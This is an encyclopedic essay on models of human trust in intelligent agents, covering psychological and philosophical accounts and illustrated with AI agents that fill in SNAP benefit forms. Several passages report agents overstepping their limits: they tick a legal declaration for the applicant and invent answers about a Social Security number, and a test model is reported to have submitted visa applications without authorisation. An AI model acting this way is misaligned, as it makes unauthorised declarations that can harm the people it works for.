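# Models of trust in intelligent agents and their links to fairness, culture and ethics

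## What it means to trust an intelligent agent

An intelligent agent is software or a robot that perceives its situation and chooses actions towards a goal with some independence. Examples include autopilots, chatbots that search the web and programs that fill in forms. People who hand a task to such an agent can seldom check how it works, so it matters a great deal how much they trust it and whether that trust is justified. Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1970s, at first mostly in automated controls at work, and interest has grown fast with AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,156 studies from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. It found a fragmented field, with many definitions of trust and few theories fitted to particular settings.

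A claim for food benefits is a good example, because the form is long and a small mistake can cost a family its food money. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans on low incomes buy food. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes the results of a 2026 test. Staff at Propel, a company that works on technology for the US safety net, asked two consumer products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in SNAP applications for an invented single woman with no income, rent of $1,000 a month and $5,000 in the bank. The staff did not submit any applications.

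Both agents found the official websites in California and Florida, worked out a missing postcode and entered most of the woman's details correctly. Claude Cowork also noticed that the balance on a bank statement differed from the balance on the form. Other steps went badly. The phone number in the instructions had one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits, although Claude Cowork had identified the error. Where the form required a Social Security number, which neither agent had, ChatGPT Agent wrote that the applicant did not have one, and Claude Cowork wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked a box confirming that she had read the legal statement. Propel calls the test exploratory. It does not establish error rates, and later agents may well do better, but it shows the kinds of things that can go right and wrong when someone delegates a claim.

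### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most cited definition of trust in this field: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. About a quarter of the studies that Benk and colleagues reviewed cite it. An agent here is a machine or another person who acts on someone's behalf. The woman in the example has a goal (a correct claim), is uncertain whether the agent understands the rules, and is vulnerable because she will go short if it does not. Her neighbour, who has no claim to make, may think the agent excellent, but does not yet trust it under this definition because the neighbour does not depend on it for anything.

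Reliance is the act of depending on an agent, for example by letting it fill in a form and sending off the result. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older theory from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person may trust a machine but not rely on it because they have no time to set it up, or because they find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

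By contrast, the organisational scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two definitions by proposing that people form the intention after weighing their attitude to the agent against the risk they see in the situation. A driver may sincerely praise a navigation system and still take the usual road to work. It is useful to keep the word "trust" for the attitude, as Lee and See do, because researchers who count every use of a machine as trust cannot separate its effect from the effects of workload or of a person's confidence in their own skill.

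People often rely on an intelligent agent without trusting it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who compared answers from AI and from human experts. The students thought less of the AI's answers but relied on them more. One called AI "terrible at math", and a student stuck at two in the morning had nobody else to ask. A benefits claimant whose deadline is tomorrow is in much the same position if the benefits office is closed. It is also possible to trust an agent without relying on it. The US government's website America.gov, which opened in September 2026, uses Google's AI to answer questions about benefits and guide people through applications. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that the site cannot file an application, a function planned for 2027, so even a claimant who trusts it has to file some other way.

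An agent's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make it deserve trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of those qualities, and it may be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that this can happen when people trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice. People can also trust an agent without first judging it. Some have a high propensity to trust, meaning that they are generally ready to trust before they know anything about the particular agent.

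It is less settled which qualities make an agent trustworthy. Lee and See's diagram of appropriate trust equates trustworthiness with capability, which suits an autopilot fairly well but form-filling agents less well. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public web form. The department processed none of them, and officials called this use of government systems unauthorised and fraudulent. The model was evidently able to submit the form but should not have done so, just as the agents in Propel's test should have left the legal tick-box alone, though they had no difficulty with it. Psychological models therefore add benevolence and integrity to ability.

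Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can and will do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the agent deserves, and undertrust is less. Calibrated trust can be very low if the agent is poor. It also has to be specific to the task. An agent that reliably finds the right website but copies phone numbers unreliably deserves high trust for the first task and low trust for the second, so no single level can be correct. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explanations that AI systems give to lay users, therefore treats average trust as the wrong target. The goal is instead for users to recognise when a system is reliable and adapt.

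Even calibrated trust does not guarantee a sensible decision, because a person can still misjudge the alternative to relying on the agent. Wisniewski and colleagues imagine a commuter with plenty of time and an outdated navigation system that suggests a detour. The commuter knows exactly how unreliable the system is but has too little faith in their own route, so they take the detour when they should not.

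*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) goes further and questions the idea of calibration itself. Trust can be said to match trustworthiness only if somebody knows which outputs are correct, the standard of correctness doesn't change, and the choice is already defined. In the paper's example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool for the faster of two paths. The tool correctly names the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement of distance, but the useful question was whether to walk on at all. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems. Most of a benefits form fits that description, since an entry such as a phone number is right or wrong. Whether the woman should apply now or seek some other help first is closer to the hiker's problem, and calibrated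 trust in the agent does little to settle it.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, with or without malice, and it leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to adopt its mistakes. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. When a navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Lee and See contrast this misuse with the disuse of automated controllers by paper mill operators, who rejected them and so lost much of the benefit. A caseworker misuses an intelligent agent by approving its forms unread, while retyping every correct field would be disuse.

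False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 benefit applications contain a serious error, and that a checking tool flags 9 of those 10 but also flags a tenth of the 990 sound applications. Of its 108 warnings, 99 are false, so it is sensible for staff to learn to ignore them, even though the tool catches 90% of serious errors.

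Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard to the people left to supervise it. This places part of the blame on designers and managers instead of users. If an office gives caseworkers two minutes for each form, they will approve forms unread whether or not they trust the agent. For the same reason, overtrust and misuse do not always occur together, though Lee and See link them. The students who used AI at night relied on it heavily but trusted it little. Making the tool more accurate or explaining it better might not change how much they rely on it, because they chose it for its availability.

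### Four people and one agent

Four parties can trust or distrust the same agent for different reasons. The user gives the agent a task and acts on what it produces. The operator deploys the agent, sets its limits and is responsible for it (in older studies of automation, "operator" means the person at the controls). A decision subject is someone an automated system makes decisions about, who may never have chosen to use it. Members of the public may have no dealings with the agent but still be affected by its wider effects.

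Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a trial in Riverside County, where about a dozen staff of a county commission use an agent to fill in benefit applications. Here the caseworker is the user and the commission is the operator. While the caseworker talks with a client, the agent searches the office's databases and completes the form. It marks each field it has filled and explains why it chose the data, and the caseworker then corrects and approves the result. The client has much less evidence for judging the agent. One speaker quoted in the article says that clients grow more comfortable with the tool as staff grow more confident in it. This is the speaker's impression and was not measured, but it is plausible that clients judge the agent mainly by watching the caseworker.

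Clients become decision subjects when the state itself uses AI to handle their cases. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers have included money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and warns that people could lose benefits because of a machine's mistake. The woman in the example could then be both the user of her own agent and a decision subject of Florida's system. She can stop using her own agent at any time, but she can only put up with the state's system or contest it, so her continued dealings with it are no evidence that she trusts it. This position has received little research attention. Benk and colleagues placed just 8 of their 1,156 studies in law, public policy and administration.

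Operators also have a stake in how an agent behaves, because they may have to answer for it. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* describes how Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, began submitting SNAP applications for its customers in 2015 and named itself as their authorised representative. States received forms full of stray symbols, and Intuit soon closed the service. Human helpers in the benefits system range from assisters, who carry no legal liability, to representatives, who act fully in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Because an AI agent cannot bear liability under US law, Propel wants agents to act as assisters and never to sign unless the user also sees the complete text.

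Widespread use of such agents can also affect people who don't use them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources linked a surge in requests to government services to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blamed AI-written claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. The method cannot establish that AI caused the surges. If AI did cause them, an agent that serves each of its users perfectly could still lengthen everyone's wait, which would give people who have never used it reason to distrust it. A government that responded with fees would also shut out the poorest applicants.

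### What a model of trust is for

A model of trust is a simplified account of what trust consists of, what causes it or what follows from it. Some are diagrams and others are equations. People build them for four purposes.

Some models of trust describe what people feel, for example whether claimants find an agent reassuring and why. Others predict what people will do. A county might want to know, for instance, how many caseworkers will stop checking an agent's work after a month without errors. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that descriptive models often contain parts that are hard to measure, which limits their use for prediction. Predictive models usually rely on a measure that researchers can observe, which is how much people rely on the agent, but this is an imperfect stand-in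 for trust.

Models of trust can also guide an agent's own choices. An agent that estimates how closely its user is checking could stop and ask about the phone number when it expects the user to miss the error, and software agents can use a trust score to choose which other agents to deal with. The remaining purpose is to determine when trust is deserved, which requires an account of the agent's real qualities and of what people may rightly expect from it. A model that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. For example, a model could accurately predict that tired claimants will accept whatever the agent writes without giving them any reason to do so.

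Four tests help to decide whether a model suits its purpose. The first is whose trust it covers. A model based on the choices of users, who can switch a machine off, may not apply to people who are subject to the machine's decisions but can't switch it off. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of discussions on Reddit, sorted the people who expressed trust or distrust into ten categories, including users, software developers, artists and educators.

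The evidence a model uses also matters. The same study sorted people's reasons into six kinds, including personal experience, reports from media or experts, and views of the companies responsible. A model that uses only the agent's record of successes and failures will not account for a claimant who has never used the agent and distrusts the firm behind it.

Trust also changes over time. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish dispositional trust, which a person has before using a system, from learned trust, which comes from experience with a particular system, and situational trust, which can shift from moment to moment with workload or mood. A single questionnaire after a single task cannot separate the three. That may do little harm for a claimant who applies once, but a caseworker uses the agent every day, so a model of the caseworker's trust has to change as the agent's record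 does.

The last test is whether the model represents moral expectations, which an error rate alone cannot capture. Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 distinguished the expectation of competent performance from the expectation that others will honour a duty to put our interests above their own. People hold the second expectation of a lawyer or a doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to hold it of software, and to feel betrayed when the software fails.

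Wisniewski and colleagues' model does better on some of these tests than on others. It covers one user and one decision. It can take in plenty of evidence, since past experience, temperament and the situation all shape what the user perceives, but it has no rule for revising those perceptions after a mistake. It could include a moral expectation only as another possible loss, so it would treat a false declaration in the claimant's name as the same kind of thing as arriving late for work. The model can still explain why a claimant with an accurate view of the agent fills in the form by hand, but it is of little help in deciding whether the agent may sign for her.

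## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, though they disagree about what the extra part is. Much of this work concerns trust between people, but it is also relevant to the benefits claimant and her form-filling agent. If the extra part is something that no machine has, she can rely on the agent as she relies on a lift, but she cannot properly trust it.

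### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), drew the distinction between trust and reliance from which most later work starts. For Baier, trusting a person means relying on their goodwill, and people who do so "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

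Reliance can continue after trust has gone. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They are then relying on fear to deter someone who may wish them harm.

Baier also describes trust as letting someone else look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. An agent that ticks a legal declaration in a claimant's name oversteps in much the same way, but it is less clear whether the agent has betrayed her or is simply faulty software.

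Betrayal is an awkward test of trust even between people. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore Baier's words "or at least let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. Trust also seems possible without any prospect of betrayal, as when parents lend a teenager the car half expecting misuse but hoping that being given responsibility will make the teenager more responsible. *Betraying Trust* (2017) separates feeling betrayed from actually being betrayed. This distinction matters for machines because a questionnaire can record that a claimant feels betrayed by an agent, but it cannot settle whether an agent is capable of betrayal.

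### Three accounts of trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trusting someone to do something. In all three, the person who trusts is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent, and is vulnerable if the other fails. The accounts differ over the other's motive.

On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the other will perform, whatever the motive. Machines easily meet this standard, since a caseworker who has watched an agent complete fifty forms correctly has good grounds for predicting that it will complete the next one correctly. Critics object that this makes trust the same as reliance. They give the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. These women can predict good treatment, so on the rational account they can trust him, but most people would call him reliable rather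 than trustworthy.

On the affective account, trusting someone requires confidence in their goodwill. The philosopher Karen Jones added, in her early work, that we expect the people we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. An agent that feels nothing fails this test, even if it writes warmly. But goodwill is a doubtful requirement even for trust between people, since a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

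On the normative account, trust involves an expectation about what the other ought to do. This expectation can differ from a prediction. A claimant may predict that the benefits office will lose her form and still hold that it ought not to. She can say the same of an agent that signs for her, but "ought" usually implies that someone can be blamed, and Ryan argues that an agent cannot be blamed. Other versions of the account are less strict about motive. Margaret Urban Walker allows that a trustworthy person may act from fear of penalties, so the sexist employer is a problem for both her account and the rational one.

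### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that both AI technology and the people and organisations behind it should be trustworthy. Ryan accepts this demand for the people and organisations but rejects it for the technology.

1. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, and reliance only to disappointment.
2. Only someone who can act from goodwill or from a moral commitment can betray.
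3. AI has no feelings, so it cannot act from goodwill.
4. AI cannot be morally responsible for what it does, so it cannot have a moral commitment.
5. AI does satisfy the rational account, but a prediction that ignores motives is only reliance.
6. Nothing is trustworthy unless it is the kind of thing people can trust.

Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy, and that "trustworthy AI" is a misleading term for policy.

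Ryan draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to show that trust is more than prediction. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they may reasonably differ over whether to trust that person. Peace treaties and amnesties also depend on trusting people with a bad record. Ryan illustrates betrayal with Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light on an urgent drive to hospital. Tavani would feel let down but thinks it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its program did not allow it to do anything else.

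The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its six premises. The fifth is the most open to challenge. Ryan excludes the rational account largely because it does not allow for betrayal, but a defender of that account does not agree that trust must include the possibility of betrayal. The argument also does not fully match Ryan's own definition of trust, which concerns what the person who trusts *thinks* about the other's motive. A claimant who sincerely believes that a chatbot cares about her meets this definition, even though she has poor grounds for her belief. The argument is therefore better at showing that such trust is misplaced, as Ryan also calls it, than that it never happens.

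Ryan also worries about the consequences of calling AI trustworthy. If a self-driving car crashes because of a faulty decision, its manufacturer should not be able to blame the car's autonomy. This is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it does not show that passengers cannot trust the car, since patients trust nurses even though hospitals are responsible for what their nurses do.

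### Replies that widen the idea of trust

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh denies that a robot's real motives matter. People can experience a robot as a kind of social partner, and if it plays that part well, they develop what he calls "quasi-trust" or "virtual trust". He also argues that trust often grows out of living and working together, before anyone has decided to trust. This accounts for people who trust a machine against their better judgement, which is hard to explain if trust is a calculated prediction. Ryan replies that quasi-trust can deceive people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. The two positions are largely compatible, since Coeckelbergh explains how trust arises and Ryan denies that it is deserved. Coeckelbergh himself recommends adjusting robots' appearance so that people expect the right things of them.

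Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), argues that predicting an agent's behaviour without regard to its motives can be trust, not only reliance. The paper starts with software agents that have no feelings and deal with one another. A buying agent divides a seller's past successes by its total attempts at a similar task and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a seller with 47 successes in 50 attempts scores 0.94 and qualifies. The buyer then skips further research and does not supervise the sale. Taddeo calls this "e-trust" and treats it as a property of the purchase, because it changes how the purchase happens. If it were a separate relation between buyer and seller, trusting someone to deliver a parcel would imply trusting them as a lawyer too.

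Taddeo gives a formula for the level of e-trust:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of its resources, such as time and energy, that the trusting agent spends on supervising the other or doing the work itself, and y is its level of trust. Trust is 1 (full trust) when the agent spends nothing, only 0.125 when it spends a quarter, 0 when it spends half, and −1 (full distrust) when it spends everything. The cube represents the influence of the context. A designer may choose another odd power, so the curve is a design decision, not an empirical result.

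The formula is reasonable for software whose criteria a designer has set. Applied to people, it would attribute full trust to a caseworker who approves forms without reading them only for lack of time. Taddeo extends the theory to people by leaving open how they judge trustworthiness, so a customer who researches a bank and one who picks a bank at random can both trust their banks. Under this wider definition, trust makes the relation advantageous to the person who trusts. That is hard to reconcile with overtrust, since the customer who chose at random may have picked a bad bank. In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo (2017) applies the same idea to systems that combine people and machines.

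In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) traces part of the dispute to predictability. People who say we can only rely on software agents expect them to be fully predictable, while those who say we can trust them point out that interacting agents always produce some surprises. This unpredictability weakens the comparison with lifts. A claimant who delegates a whole application leaves the agent many choices she cannot foresee.

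*Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust but argues that things without motives can betray us too. A novice climber who constantly worries about the rope and an experienced one who gives it no thought both rely on it, but only the experienced climber trusts it. To trust something to do a task, in this sense, is to be disposed to accept that it will do it and to brush aside doubts, though strong evidence can still break the habit. After a head-on car crash, Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers' goodwill and relied on them as much as before, but could not stop being suspicious of them. Neither a changed prediction nor a changed view of their motives explains this loss of trust.

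According to Nguyen, people build the things they trust into their own thinking and acting, so a phone that starts scrolling at random provokes something like the reaction to a failing memory, while a collapsed bookshelf is only annoying. Nguyen calls this reaction alienation, which is a form of betrayal or close to it, but does not claim that objects deserve moral blame. Ryan could therefore accept this description and still deny that it amounts to betrayal in his sense. The account is still useful because it points to something observable, whether people check the things they trust, but it gives no guidance on when they should. A caseworker who no longer thinks about an agent's entries has more attention for the client, but if the agent is unreliable, she is also misusing it.

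### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) separates the system that people trust from the party that bears the obligation. It builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment to do something and will do it, whatever their motive. The paper uses "contract" for any expectation about how a system will behave, such as that it will not discriminate by race. The word implies that the developer is obliged to meet that expectation.

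An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept vulnerability to its actions. That trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and the test is whether changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust. Someone who trusts a system because its screens look professional would still trust it if its accuracy collapsed, so their trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent. Warranted trust therefore requires more than a level of trust that matches the system's quality, since the match can be luck.

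The contract has to be explicit because "I trust it to be correct" is too vague. Suppose a credit-scoring model correctly assesses 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. Overall, it does no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still anticipate where the model will be right, and can trust it for salaried applicants within those limits.

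One weakness of the definition is that it requires only that an agent be "capable" of keeping a contract. The agents in Propel's test were surely capable of leaving the legal tick-box alone, so they would count as trustworthy to a contract they broke. *Trust in AI* (2022) avoids this by scoring how likely a model is to succeed on a contract, given evidence about its behaviour. People then weigh the scores for many contracts together with the risks to decide how closely a human should be involved. A fixed contract also deals badly with exceptions. Tavani's chauffeur, for example, let its passengers down even though it kept to its task of protecting them on the road.

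Jacovi and colleagues keep part of Baier's distinction. They call it trust only when the user attributes intentions to the machine, and reliance otherwise, so one person may trust a program that another only relies on. They also hold that trust requires the person to perceive a risk. This conflicts with Nguyen's view that the climber who trusts the rope most completely has stopped thinking about it.

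### Trusting the makers instead

Another reply is that people who say they trust a machine really trust its makers. Ryan argues that eBay users trust the company to treat them fairly and merely rely on its algorithms. Sanford Goldberg similarly argues that anger at a broken phone is aimed at the manufacturer. This view explains why people demand apologies and compensation from companies, and it places responsibility on someone who can bear it.

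Treating trust in an agent as trust in its makers is much worse at explaining trust that varies from one object or task to another. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether it is still sound, which the manufacturer's good intentions do not establish. Similarly, a claimant may trust an agent to find the right website but not to copy a phone number, though the same company is behind both abilities. Makers also do not fully understand or control systems that learn, so confidence in how an agent will behave cannot simply be confidence in what its makers intended. Ryan can answer that all of this is reliance on the agent and not trust. But then what the claimant decides to check depends on that reliance, and her trust in the company explains only whom she will blame.

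### Machines that give reasons and make promises

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, partly because more general AI was still speculative in 2020. That description does not fit chatbots that fill in forms, explain their choices and say what they will do next. His premises about feeling and responsibility could still hold, because they do not depend on how many tasks a system can perform. But a machine that can converse appears to satisfy different accounts of trust from one that cannot.

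In 2012, Coeckelbergh listed the use of moral language, including promises, among the preconditions of trust between people. Robots could not yet even appear to meet this precondition, but chatbots now can. They can also appear to satisfy Jones's later view that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. For example, an agent may check a form again when a claimant writes that her children will go hungry if it is wrong. But on Jones's view a trustworthy person cannot be indifferent, so Ryan's claim that nothing matters to an AI would still count against calling an AI trustworthy.

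Hawley's account is more favourable to machines because it requires no particular motive. The question is then whether an agent that writes "I will ask you before I submit this" has made a commitment. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit and to come from a person's role, so they are easy to find. But people who break commitments can normally be asked to put things right. An agent can write an apology, but it cannot bear legal liability in the United States, so any compensation would have to come from the company behind it. More plausibly, the promise commits the company, if anyone, and the claimant learns what to expect from the agent's words.

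According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands how the system actually reached its answer and recognises that method as a good one. A fluent explanation may meet neither condition. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee the right action, as Claude Cowork's handling of the faulty phone number showed.

### Choosing a model

Lee and See's definition of trust does not mention motive, so it covers trust in machines. Ryan would call the attitude they describe "reliance", but researchers need that word for the act of depending on a machine. Using "trust" for the attitude is harmless as long as nobody takes the word to mean that the machine cares about its users or can be blamed.

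The rational account suits models that predict behaviour from an agent's record, and Taddeo's version suits software that has to choose a partner. Such a model needs a rule for turning its estimate into a decision because, as Durante notes, assessments of trustworthiness come in degrees but one either trusts or does not. The affective account requires a model of what users believe about an agent's intentions, which could help explain why a claimant confides in a chatbot. However, if Ryan is right about feelings, a high score for perceived goodwill is a warning sign.

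A normative model needs at least three parties: the claimant, the agent and whoever is accountable for the agent's mistakes. It is the natural choice for deciding whether an agent may sign a form, because it can represent a false declaration as a wrong done to the claimant as well as a loss.

Nguyen's account supports modelling trust by tracking how often people check an agent's work over time. Such models have to distinguish a caseworker who has stopped checking because they trust the agent from one who no longer has time to check. Questionnaires measure this kind of trust poorly, because asking people whether an agent is reliable prompts them to consider a question that, on this account, trust keeps out of mind.

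The contractual account requires a separate estimate for each expectation. For an agent like those in Propel's test, a good average could hide a very low estimate for leaving legal declarations to the claimant. Making those declarations for her is the failure most likely to get her into trouble.

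## What people judge before they trust an agent

Most psychological models of how people come to trust a machine describe a sequence of steps. A person notices cues, such as a run of correct answers, a friendly tone or a hospital's logo, and uses them to judge the agent's qualities. This judgement is the agent's perceived trustworthiness. If it is favourable enough for the risk involved, the person becomes willing to be vulnerable to the agent and usually goes on to rely on it. Trust as an attitude comes between the judgement and the willingness, although Wisniewski and colleagues treat it as the judgement itself.

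Most of the disagreement is about what goes into the judgement. In an invented example, a woman with hay fever asks a medical chatbot what she should take. The chatbot replies that a steroid nasal spray works well for most people, and it recommends a brand whose maker pays the chatbot's operator for the recommendation. A cheaper spray with the same active ingredient would work just as well. Everything the chatbot writes is true, but it mentions neither the cheaper spray nor the payment. Something is plainly wrong with this advice, and a good model of trust should account for it.

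### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) tried to explain why one person at work trusts another. Companies were moving to self-managed teams, where managers could no longer watch everyone and had to trust them instead. More than twenty earlier works had listed qualities that earn trust, and one listed ten. Mayer and his co-authors argued that three cover nearly all of them.

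Ability means skill in a particular domain. Colleagues may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted person seems to want to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". The paper's example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who pursues profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but most people would not call that integrity.

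These qualities can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one of them can undermine trust. A mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague may use the colleague's confessed mistake in whatever way most helps the company. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to tell whom can wreck a career by accident. The paper gives no rule for combining the three qualities and no minimum level of each that trust requires, so it can't be used to predict whether great ability will make up for doubtful benevolence.

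The last two parts of the model are propensity to trust and perceived risk. Propensity to trust sets a person's starting level of trust before there is any evidence, and it can also strengthen the effect of the three judgements. People act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. The woman might take the chatbot's advice about a nasal spray but ignore its advice about chest pain, even though her opinion of the chatbot is the same in both cases.

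On this account, people need more than predictability to trust someone. If a manager always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others, while evidence of benevolence takes time to collect. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question therefore has almost no evidence of its benevolence.

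The model handles the paid recommendation well if the woman knows about it. Her view of the chatbot's ability stays high, but her view of its benevolence should fall because the definition rules out help given for profit. Her view of its integrity should also fall if she thinks medical advisers ought to declare payments. If she never finds out about the payment, none of these judgements changes. Every model of perceived trustworthiness has this limit, since it can account for such a problem but the person still needs a cue to notice it.

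The model is hard to apply to software for other reasons too. It covers only parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so it fits a chatbot only as far as users see the chatbot as more than a mechanism. A farmer who plants a crop, for example, takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The model also covers only two parties. Mayer and colleagues observe that employees stop doubting a manager's integrity once they learn that a strange decision came from higher up. The woman could likewise excuse the chatbot and blame its operator, whom the model leaves out.

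### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See adapted these qualities to machines by pairing them with three bases of trust that Lee and Neville Moray had proposed in 1992. Ability corresponds to performance, which is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Integrity corresponds to process, which is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, which is why the designers made the automation and whether people are using it as intended.

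The translation is useful because nobody has to decide whether an autopilot is kind or principled, and a designer can supply information for each basis of trust: a record of results, an account of the method and a statement of what the machine is for. But purpose differs from benevolence because it concerns what the designers wanted, not what the other party wants for the person who trusts. This difference seldom matters with an autopilot, since designer and pilot both want the aircraft to land safely.

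They differ in the case of the chatbot. Its designers built it to answer medical questions and promote a spray, and it does both, so it fully meets the definition of purpose. Lee and See also write that purpose reflects a positive orientation towards the user, and on that broader reading the payment counts against the chatbot. But they summarise benevolence as an alignment of motives and leave out the words about profit. The chatbot's motives largely align with the woman's, because she wants her hay fever treated and the spray will treat it.

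Replacing integrity with process causes a similar loss. For Lee and See, a sound process is understandable to users and seems capable of achieving their goals. A ranking that always puts the paid brand first can meet both conditions, because it is easy to understand and still leads users to a spray that works.

People also infer one basis from another. According to Lee and See, they take good performance as a sign of a good method, and a good method as a sign that the designers had good intentions. This usually saves effort, but here it misleads, because each accurate answer makes the operator's motives look better. The same paper suggests that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile, and that a mismatch between stated intentions and actions is especially damaging. If the woman discovered the payment, her trust could fall a long way even though the chatbot had never given her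 a wrong answer.

### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe analytic, analogical and affective processes by which people judge an agent's performance, process and purpose. Analytic judgment means weighing evidence, for instance by comparing several of a chatbot's answers with a medical reference book. Analogical judgment means placing the agent in a familiar category or relying on its reputation, as when people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's training and regulation. Affective judgment is quicker than either, and a person may feel at ease with an agent or uneasy about it.

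A chatbot on a hospital's website can gain considerable trust by analogy with the hospital itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, suggests that trust in diagnostic AI may come from trust in the health system as well as from perceived accuracy. Small changes in wording can also affect how people feel about an agent, even when they don't improve its advice. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

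All three routes can miss the payment. The facts are correct, so checking them will not reveal it, and the woman would have to look up prices or find out who funds the chatbot. Analogy may make her even less likely to notice if she expects doctors to recommend treatments without being paid to do so, and expects the same of a chatbot that writes like a doctor. Feeling may give her the best chance of noticing the payment, if the answer happens to sound like an advertisement.

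### Where trust comes from

In a 2015 review of research on automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir instead sorted trust by its sources, into the same dispositional, situational and learned trust that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish. They traced dispositional trust to lasting features of the person, such as age, personality and culture. They divided learned trust into initial learned trust, which comes from reputation and experience with similar systems, and dynamic learned trust, which comes from watching the system perform.

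It is useful to separate a person's disposition to trust from the other factors because a readiness to trust machines is not the same as overtrust. Lee and See report that people with a high propensity to trust others are no more gullible than anyone else. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Readiness to trust a machine may even go with closer attention to what it does.

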